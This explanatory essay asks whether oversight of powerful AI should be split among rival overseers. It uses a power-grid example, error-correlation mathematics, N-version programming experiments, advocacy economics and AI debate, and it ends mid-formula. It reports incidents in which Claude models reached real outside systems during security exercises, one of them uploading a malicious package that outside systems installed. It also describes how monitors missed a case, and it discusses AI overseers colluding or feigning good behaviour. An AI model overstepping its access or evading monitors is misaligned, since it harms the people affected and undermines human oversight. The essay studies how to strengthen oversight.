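# Should control of a powerful AI system be split among rival overseers?

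## What does it mean to split control among rival overseers?

Overseeing an AI system means inspecting what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and stopping it when it is not. An overseer is any person, institution or AI system with the power to do some part of this. The main overseer of most powerful AI systems is the company that built them. Some researchers and policymakers think no single overseer is enough. They propose having several rival overseers, whose interests conflict so that each gains by exposing what another misses or hides.

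AI companies have begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-level access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

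"Control" is a looser word than "oversight". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, whoever is in control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Control is also relative. One group may have it where another has lost it, and a group may lose control over some detail while keeping it over what matters more. The loop can be divided among overseers, with one body sensing while another decides, or with several sharing the decisions. Proposals for splitting control differ mainly in which part of the loop they divide.

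### Why one overseer may not be enough

AI systems can now work for many hours on real computers without a person approving each step, and they sometimes do harm that their developers neither wanted nor foresaw. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

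The same account shows how a single overseer errs. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which came to light only after staff assembled files to share with METR. Anthropic also tested afterwards whether its monitors, AI models that read another model's actions or outputs and flag suspicious ones, would have caught the incidents. One group of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents, and a model that did try to deceive its monitor would presumably be harder to catch.

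An overseer may also see a problem and keep quiet because it has come to depend on those it inspects or to share their outlook, which is usually called capture. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Two months later, METR provided some evidence against the charge of capture by disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This disagreement does not answer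 the point about revocable authority, which concerns what METR could do if Anthropic stopped listening.

Finally, even an alert and independent overseer may abuse its position. An overseer that alone approves what a powerful AI system does can also use the system for its own benefit, and the temptation grows as the system becomes more capable.

### An example: the power grid

Suppose an AI system maintains the software that balances supply and demand on a regional power grid. It can propose changes but cannot install anything itself, and three overseers must review each proposal. The company's own monitor reads the change and the reasoning behind it. An outside auditor can run the change on a simulated copy of the grid. A regulator answers to the government if there is a blackout.

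The AI system might propose two changes to a power grid. One repairs a fault that would shut down a substation in the next heatwave. The other looks like routine tidying, but with it in place the system could later alter the grid's settings without review. Approving the second change is a miss, and blocking the first is a false alarm. Either mistake can cause a blackout, so an overseer that refuses everything is not safe.

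The three overseers also want different things. Delay costs the company money. The auditor builds its reputation by finding flaws, if it does not depend on the company for its fees. Officials at the regulator may fear blame for a blackout more than they value a prompt repair.

### Redundancy, separation and rivalry

A call for "more than one overseer" can mean several things, and people often run them together.

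Redundancy means having more than one overseer do the same job. For example, the company might run a second monitor over every proposed change to the grid. How much this helps depends on error correlation, the degree to which two overseers err on the same cases. It is zero if their errors are unrelated and one if they are identical. A second copy of the same monitor adds very little, since reasoning that misled the first copy will probably mislead the second. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or condition makes several overseers fail at once. Monitors with different designs can do better. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors that missed the Mythos 5 case caught the others, and a newer set that blocks actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably, though one company ran all of these monitors.

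Separation means giving overseers different powers. On the grid, the auditor might only test changes and the regulator only authorise them. Neither could complete the process alone, but there would be no redundancy because nothing is checked twice. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for large groups of AI agents, has the agents make the working rules, software execute them, and humans adjudicate. The agents decide what work gets done, while humans set the rules for evaluating them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) argues for such designs because a language model can make things up or drift from its objective, and no component should be able to act on such an error alone. It adds that separation has value only if the separate powers cannot collude to get round the rules.

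Whether overseers are rivals depends on what they want, not on what powers they have. Two monitors with the same powers become rivals if the operator rewards each for finding flaws that the other passed. If one superior promotes two officials for keeping projects on schedule, they are not rivals, even if their powers differ. The novelist and astrophysicist David Brin (2024) argues for this kind of rivalry in *Artificial Intelligence*, where he proposes giving AI systems separate identities and setting them against each other on our behalf, as we already do with lawyers.

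Redundancy, separation and rivalry each address a different weakness. Redundancy helps against honest mistakes, provided the overseers make different ones. Separation limits what one abusive overseer can do. Rivalry helps against capture and laziness because it gives someone a reason to speak up. An arrangement can have any one of these without the others. For example, a company that hires three friendly auditors with identical methods has weak redundancy and no separation or rivalry.

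### What an overseer may do

The powers themselves also need to be distinguished. The most basic is the power to inspect the system, its records and its test results, which does not include the power to act on what one sees. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts both monitoring and intervention as oversight, and notes that the person who monitors may leave the intervention to others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise lists an overseer's authority, such as the ability to halt the system, separately from the overseer's duties. An auditor could have a duty to find flaws in the grid software without the authority to stop changes to it.

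The power to inspect also does not include the power to report findings to outsiders. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The next month, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, but must take METR's word for what it shows.

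The remaining powers, vetoes and votes, bear on the decision. A veto lets one overseer block an action alone. A vote counts towards a quorum, the number of overseers, *t* out of *n*, who must agree before an action can go ahead. If the grid's three overseers need two approvals, the regulator alone cannot stop a change that the other two favour. If they need all three, each has a veto. In general, it takes *n* − *t* + 1 refusals to block an action, so a higher quorum makes both harmful and needed changes easier to block.

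Giving each overseer part of a key lets machines enforce their votes. The grid's computers might accept only software with a valid digital signature, while each overseer holds one part of the signing key. No engineer would then have the whole key and be able to ignore the result, as one could under an ordinary vote.

Having AI systems argue opposing sides does not split control if a single judge still decides. In the method called debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge (a person or a weaker AI model), who decides which side is right, and the winner earns the reward. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer. Suppose one AI system argues that the tidying change is harmless, another argues that it opens a hidden path, and an engineer at the regulator judges between them. The engineer hears both sides, which is better than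 hearing only the company's. But the engineer still decides alone, so the change can still go in if the engineer misunderstands the exchange or has taken a bribe.

If the signing key is divided among the company, the auditor and the regulator, and at least two of them must sign, a bribed engineer needs an accomplice. But no one has to produce an argument, and the three holders may all sign based on the same reassuring summary from the company. Dividing the key splits only the decision, unlike debate, in which rivals supply the arguments and the judge decides.

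### Ambition against ambition

The political version of the idea is much older. *The Federalist* was a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, asked how the branches of a government could be kept in their places when written limits had proved inadequate. (Alexander Hamilton claimed the essay too, but internal evidence points to James Madison.)

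Madison argues that each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the other branches and should not depend on them for pay. Those who run each branch also need the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist encroachment by the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes, so that each officer's private interest helps protect public rights. On the grid, an auditor with a reputation to win has a motive, but it lacks the means unless it can at least report. The company's monitor may have the means to block a change, but it may lack the motive because the company built it and decides what to reward.

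Madison applied the scheme flexibly. He thought judges should be appointed by whatever method best secures the special qualifications they need, and that permanent tenure would soon end their dependence on whoever appointed them. He also had doubts about the absolute veto, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones.

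Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that successful collusion among AI systems tends to become harder as their knowledge, situations and roles grow more diverse and adversarial. The same passage appears in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AI systems could reproduce the checks and balances of the US Constitution. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) contrasts this hope with Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that such systems would cooperate with one another and face humanity as a single unchecked power.

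Holden Karnofsky described a more practical version of this hope in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky suggests that an AI system may become good at choosing actions whose faults humans cannot see, but that other AI systems might see them. They could criticise its plans, audit its behaviour at random, or search for security holes before it exploits them. Training might reward the audited system for answers that humans rate highly, and the auditor for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. These rewards take the place of Madison's personal motive, since an AI monitor has no career to protect and will, at best, pursue what its training rewarded. Karnofsky also suggests using several systems to look for security holes, each rewarded only for finding something the others overlooked.

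Karnofsky did not present this as a solution. The auditors might do better by keeping quiet about the worst problems, which is a reason to make them differ from one another. The argument between two capable systems might also become too hard for a human to judge, much as an eight-year-old would struggle to decide which of two adults was lying.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the constitutional model at a larger scale. They treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want checks and balances among all four. Their proposal concerns the institutions around AI systems, whereas Karnofsky's has AI systems watch other AI systems.

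### The case for one responsible overseer

*The Federalist 70*, from the same series of essays, is the best statement of the opposing view. In it, Hamilton (1788) defended a single president against proposals for a plural executive or a council with a share in decisions, and nearly all of his argument applies to the grid.

With the heatwave two days off, one competent regulator can read the repair, test it and install it, but three overseers have to agree first. Hamilton observed that people often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, or because someone they dislike made it. Pride then keeps them opposed. A single overseer is also easier to hold responsible, because plurality, Hamilton wrote, "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". In New York the governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and when scandalous appointments followed, the governor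 blamed the council and the council blamed the governor's nominations. After a blackout, the company could likewise point to the auditor's clean report, the auditor to the limits of its access, and the regulator to both.

Small groups do not even give the safety that people want from them. Hamilton argued that a group small enough to collude easily adds to the danger, because a few officials acting together have more influence than any one of them and attract less suspicion. He thought a council of twelve was still that small, and the grid has three overseers.

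A present-day defender could add that few people are able to judge such software, and that spreading them over three bodies may leave none of the three competent. Gyges, who wants a stronger check on Anthropic, complains that METR has too few staff. The defender could also cite Chin and colleagues, who hold that the parts of a system need sufficiently aligned goals wherever their work overlaps. Rivalry deliberately gives up some of that alignment. Chin and colleagues also count decision paralysis among the ways of losing control.

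This is a strong case, but Hamilton confined it to the executive. In a legislature, he thought, speed is more often an evil than a benefit, and disagreement promotes deliberation. Restoring power during a blackout is executive work, but permanently changing the software that runs the grid is closer to making law, so a slower, divided decision may be worth the delay. The argument also depends on the public being able to watch the one person in charge. When most of the key evidence is confidential, as it was in METR's assessment, the public needs someone with access to watch the overseer and report, and that person would be a second overseer.

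Five proposals for dividing control are under discussion: AI debate, monitors from a different company than the model, keys divided among several holders, outside auditors the company does not appoint, and shared control of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems). Critics fear three failures. One is collusion, in which overseers cooperate with each other or with the overseen system against the people they are meant to serve. Another is gridlock, in which a needed action fails because the required overseers do not agree. The third is unclear accountability, in which all the overseers fail to prevent a harm and nobody can tell whose failure it was.

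## How much does a second overseer add?

The value of extra overseers can depend heavily on how correlated their errors are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, where disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, which is far better than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add nothing.

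### Joint misses

Suppose that the company's monitor misses a share *p*₁ of harmful changes to the grid software, the auditor misses a share *p*₂, and either can block a change. A harmful change then goes in only if both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often this happens, where *r* is the error correlation:

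joint misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the rate at which both overseers would miss the same problem if their errors were unrelated, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, in which *r* is the covariance of the two errors divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the amount by which the errors' joint frequency exceeds *p*₁*p*₂, and the standard deviation for an event with probability *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

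If both overseers miss 10% of harmful changes, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. Out of 1,000 harmful changes, one overseer lets 100 through, while two let through 10 at *r* = 0, 33 at *r* = 0.26 and 42 at *r* = 0.36. The last two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of AI models from different families and from the same family, respectively. In all three cases, the second overseer stops more than half of what the first one missed. But at the two measured correlations, anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the number of harmful changes that get past both overseers by a factor of three or four.

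Two overseers together never miss more harmful changes than the better one misses alone, because any change that gets past both has got past the better one. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful changes and the auditor misses 5%, then 0.5% get past both when their errors are independent, and at most 5% do when their errors are correlated. So adding an overseer who can block changes cannot let more harm through, as long as the first doesn't become less careful because someone else is watching.

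The less accurate of two candidates can be the better second overseer. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful changes, adding an auditor who misses 30%, but whose errors are unrelated to the monitor's, brings joint misses down to 3%. An auditor who misses only 10%, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the monitor's, brings them down to about 3.3%. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour safety techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail when the others do. Accuracy still matters a great deal. If two overseers each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.36, lowering the correlation to 0.26 cuts joint misses by 0.9 percentage points, while halving both miss rates instead cuts them by 2.3.

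### Failures with a common cause

Common-cause failures typically account for a tenth of all failures, according to the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025). No amount of redundancy can reduce the total failure probability below that of the common cause.

In the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, suppose that one percentage point of that 10% comes from a cause that disables them all. Two safeguards then fail together about 1.8% of the time, and three about 1.1%. With all ten, the chance of disaster is still 1%, instead of one in ten billion. Jones therefore finds that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little.

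On the grid, the common cause might be a faulty network description that the company gives to everyone. The monitor checks each change against it, the auditor builds the simulation from it, and the regulator reads a summary of it. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, separating the units, and avoiding shared control, power or location. For the auditor, this would mean measuring how the grid is connected instead of relying on the company's description.

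Dung and Mai compare seven methods of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, to see which methods could fail for the same reasons. Three methods that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on an AI system's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgments. All three might fail, for example, if a model learns early on to feign good behaviour. Debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters concepts inside a model, have mostly different weaknesses. The clearest one they share is that a model may apply the wrong lesson from its training to new situations. Dung and Mai base these judgments on argument, not measurement, so they cannot give a value for *r*. But one could make the same kind of list for the grid's overseers before choosing them.

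### The price in false alarms

Each overseer who can block changes will block some harmless ones. If any of three overseers can block a change, and each wrongly objects to 5% of harmless changes, together they block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of harmless changes when their errors are independent. Correlated errors lower that share, to 5% if all three always object to the same harmless changes.

When harmful changes are rarer, adding overseers causes more false alarms for each harmful change prevented. Suppose that 10 proposals in 10,000 are harmful, and that each overseer misses 10% of those. One overseer lets one harmful change through and blocks about 500 harmless ones. Three independent overseers let almost no harmful changes through but block about 1,425 harmless ones, which is some 925 extra false alarms to prevent one more harmful change. That may be worthwhile if the harmful change would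 black out a region, but some of the blocked changes will be repairs that the grid needs.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations that decide which projects to accept. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) compares three arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, one approval from anyone is enough. A committee accepts a project if enough members agree. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones, and polyarchies do the opposite. For three grid overseers with independent errors, each missing 10% of harmful changes and blocking 5% of harmless ones, the rules compare as follows:

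| Rule | Harmful changes that go in | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides alone | 10% | 5% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| One approval out of three is enough | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The two-out-of-three rule approves fewer harmful changes than a single overseer and blocks fewer harmless ones. Requiring all three to approve lets through even fewer harmful changes, but it blocks about twenty times as many harmless ones. The best choice depends on how common harmful changes are and how much damage each kind of error does. The 1988 paper optimises both the size of a committee and its required level of consensus, since every further evaluation also uses resources. These comparisons assume that the overseers' errors are independent. If the errors were perfectly correlated, every row of the table would be the same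 as the first.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers developed N-version programming in the hope that people who work separately will make independent errors. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions do fail independently.

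Knight and Leveson asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

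Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight did.

Knight and Leveson used the programs' individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same test if failures were independent. The probability that no program fails on a given test is then *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). If *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one fails, two or more fail together with probability 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, or about 126 times in a million tests. The actual count was ten times as high. It was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

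### Why separate authors failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Every common fault turned up at both universities, so copying was not the explanation. Some students had made the same subtle mistake. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the other did.

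Shared mistakes of this kind are one source of correlation, but programs can fail together even without them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a model by Eckhardt and Lee that needs only the assumption that some inputs are harder than others. Define the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two authors work separately, the probability that both fail on that particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

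(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Unless every input is equally hard, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their authors have nothing in common. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

The same reasoning applies to overseers. Suppose that nine in ten harmful changes to the grid are fairly easy to spot, and any competent overseer misses 5% of them, while the remaining tenth are hard and each overseer misses 55%. Each overseer then misses 10% overall. If two overseers never communicate, 3.25% of harmful changes get past both, rather than the 1% that multiplying their miss rates would give. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, even though they share no flaw or training and do not collude.

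Knight and Leveson also chose their inputs at random, while a powerful AI system trying to install a harmful change would choose what to propose. If it could recognise the hard tenth of changes and proposed only those, two overseers would both miss about 30% of them. An overseer's record on ordinary proposals may therefore be a poor guide to its value against a system that looks for changes overseers will miss.

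Keeping overseers apart doesn't stop the same inputs from being hard for all of them, but having them use different methods might. Littlewood and colleagues describe a second model, by Littlewood and Miller, in which the teams must use different methods, so an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. If the inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other, joint failures can be even rarer than independence predicts. A monitor that reads the AI system's reasoning and an auditor who runs the change on a simulated grid have a better chance of achieving this than two monitors that read the same reasoning.

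### The argument over the experiment

Proponents of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's result. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students argued that the experiment tested a casual classroom exercise, with weak standards and too little testing, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

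In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the main UCLA experiment had tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong whenever most of the programs fail together. A later NASA study, whose researchers included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. It used 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured.

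This is convincing on independence, which was all Knight and Leveson claimed to have refuted. They objected to relying on several versions for extreme reliability, such as the standard for critical aircraft systems of no more than one failure in a billion hours, but they had not shown that the technique is useless.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are more reliable than one good version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. Knight and Leveson's own data give this some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, compared the average program with the average two-out-of-three vote. Voting cut the failure rate from about 700 in a million to 37, a nineteenfold improvement. Diversity therefore helped a great deal, but far less than the theory had predicted,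 since independent failures would have brought the rate down to about one in a million.

The averages hide large differences between programs, however. The worst program accounts for about half of all the failures, and without it the improvement is elevenfold. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Anyone who could identify one of the six flawless programs in advance would not need a vote, but nobody knew which they were until after a million tests. Part of the benefit of a vote is protection against having picked a bad program.

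Hatton's argument also depends on whether the advantage of voting grows as the individual programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues found that it might shrink. In an experiment with 20 programs under six simulated conditions, voting reduced failures 64-fold when single programs failed about six times in a thousand, but only twofold when they failed about four times in 100,000. The experiment was not designed to answer this question, and the Knight and Leveson data suggest roughly the opposite. Because the evidence conflicts, we cannot take the benefit of voting for granted when the individual overseers are already good.

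### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

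Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Over half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and voting is very good at overruling one bad program. It did much less to prevent failures from shared mistakes. The worst groups failed 419 times, and at least one group in twenty failed that often.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved a little under half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% of it when one model had written all the programs. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, as one would expect if the overlap is partly due to some inputs being harder to handle.

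Aircraft makers have had to decide whether such gains are worth the trouble. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 survey, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. The grid's overseers face the same choice. If the auditor and the regulator never talk, they are less likely to talk each other into the same mistake, but neither can tell the other about a suspicious detail that means little on its own.

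## Why might arguing opponents expose what a neutral checker misses?

A neutral checker may miss harmful changes because it has little reason to look hard, or may find them and stay silent because it has little to gain from reporting them. Economists have studied when people with a stake in the outcome do better, and AI researchers have designed contests between AI systems based on the same idea.

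### Disclosing what one already knows

Many people believe that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) worked out when this is true, assuming the parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose a simulation gives each change to the grid software a safety score from 1 to 5, with a digital signature that nobody can fake. The company sees the score and can show it to the regulator or keep quiet. It always wants the change to look as safe as possible, because the regulator installs safer changes sooner. A company with a 5 will show it. Silence therefore means 4 or less, so a company with a 4 does better to show it than to let the regulator assume a lower score. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2, until only a company with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing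 its score. A regulator who follows this reasoning treats silence as a 1, and so learns the score in every case without help from a rival.

But this regulator has to know that the simulation took place, know what the company wants, and draw the right conclusion from its silence. A less alert regulator might assume an average score of 3 whenever it hears nothing, and the company could then hide a 1 or a 2. Now suppose the auditor has the same signed result and gets a bigger bonus the less the regulator thinks of the change. The company gains by showing a 4 or a 5 and the auditor gains by showing a 1 or a 2, so if both keep quiet, the score is 3 and the regulator's assumption is correct.

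Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a company hides low scores to win approval, a second party that also wants approval would hide them too. For competition to bring out every fact that matters, someone who has the evidence for each one must gain by showing it.

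The ban on forgery also matters a great deal. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two perfectly informed experts who only give advice, which they can slant as they like. The experts never reveal everything in equilibrium, and if both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second one never helps. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies an intermediate case, in which people can distort their reports but lose something by doing so. It finds that the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and as simple as possible is for the decision maker to consult people with opposed interests one after another, in public. For the grid, this would mean an open hearing in which the auditor responds to the company, instead of private letters from each to the regulator.

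### Paying partisans to search

Often nobody has the evidence yet, and someone must find it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why two partisans may do this more cheaply than one neutral investigator. They argue that an employer often cannot tell how hard an investigator searched, or prove how good the evidence was, so the investigator's pay has to depend on the final decision, which everyone can see.

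Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model with three possible decisions. Suppose the regulator must decide whether to raise, lower or maintain the grid's reserve generating capacity. Evidence of worsening storms favours raising it, and evidence that new batteries respond faster favours lowering it. With both pieces of evidence, or neither, the regulator leaves the reserve unchanged. Say each search costs an investigator $12,000 in effort and succeeds 40% of the time.

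With two partisans, the regulator pays one only if the reserve goes up and the other only if it goes down. Each earns the bonus when it finds its evidence and the other finds nothing, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A bonus of $50,000 is worth $12,000 on average, which is just enough to justify the search. The regulator pays $24,000 on average for both searches.

Now suppose that one neutral investigator does both searches and earns a bonus if the reserve changes in either direction, since a bonus for leaving it alone would reward doing nothing. One search changes the reserve 40% of the time, but two searches change it only 48% of the time, because the evidence cancels out when both succeed. The second search costs as much as the first but adds only eight percentage points to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus has to be $150,000 to make the second search worthwhile. The regulator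 then pays $72,000 on average, three times as much as for the partisans.

If a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, each partisan needs a bonus of *K*/(*x*(1 − *x*)), while the neutral investigator needs *K*/(*x*(1 − 2*x*)). When searches succeed half the time or more, no bonus will persuade the neutral investigator to do both searches. Partisans lose this advantage if the employer can check the work directly, for example by giving an auditor a fixed list of tests and inspecting the logs.

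The order of the searches also affects the cost. If one partisan finds evidence early, the other can at best keep the reserve unchanged, which earns nothing, so they give up. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to pay when the reserve stays unchanged, and would sometimes reward someone who found nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that taking turns avoids this extra cost, because the regulator can set the second partisan's bonus after seeing what the first one found. The drawback is a slower decision, or less searching in the same time.

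### The debate game

In AI debate, too, the sides take turns and their rewards depend on the decision. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play each other many times, which is how AI systems became so strong at Go. Unlike Dewatripont and Tirole's partisans, neither system is assigned a side, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope both will learn to tell the truth, because they think it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

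*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a software change, and a debate over whether the tidying change to the grid software is safe to install would go much the same way. One system, the defender, says the change is safe. The other, the critic, says it is unsafe and names one function that accepts new grid settings without checking who sent them. The defender replies that the function calls a standard library that does the checking, and cites the library's documentation. The critic responds that the grid's computers run an older version of the library, which the documentation does not describe.

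The judge, an engineer at the regulator, can now look up the version number. The engineer doesn't need to read the thousands of other lines in the change, or even understand most of the function. If the critic is right, the defender loses, and it would have done better to answer "unsafe" at the start. Training should gradually teach it to do so.

This works because a debate follows one path through a much larger tree of arguments. The full case for the change might cover hundreds of functions, with several points and counterpoints about each. The judge could not read it all, but the critic can go straight to the weakest part, and refuting one essential point is enough. Irving and colleagues would also count a debater as beaten if it dropped its argument and switched to another. The debate ends when the losing side has no further statement that it expects to change the judge's mind. It should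 not end just because the judge feels sure, since the engineer might have felt sure after the defender cited the library, and would have been wrong.

A neutral reviewer with the same skill could easily spend a week on the wrong functions, whereas the critic has a reason to find the right one. But the debaters must not be able to forge the fact that decides the debate, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model. If the engineer had to take the defender's word for the version number, the debate would not show who was right.

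### How much a limited judge could settle

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how far this narrowing can go. Suppose the defender claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The defender must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper, so the defender must be wrong about at least one of them. If it says 97 and 76, the critic points to the upper half, and the defender has to split that half in two.

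After ten splits, the defender and critic are arguing about a single number, which the defender calls prime and the critic does not. The judge has to do some addition and test that one number, instead of testing all 1,024. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a judge could settle the count for all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, more than a million trillion trillion of them, in a hundred splits.

Irving and colleagues also prove a general theorem about what such a judge can settle. They replace the human with a polynomial-time judge, a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or its cube. This is a standard way of saying that the judge's work stays manageable as questions get longer. How much the judge can settle depends on the help it gets:

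- Working alone, the judge can settle only the questions it can answer directly, a class that computer scientists call P.
- With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. This class is NP.
- With a defender and a critic, it can settle questions of the form "is there a statement that survives every possible reply?", and each further exchange allows harder questions.
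- If the number of exchanges can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice cannot tell whether a single opening move is good, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score. In symbols, the defender has a winning strategy if

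∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

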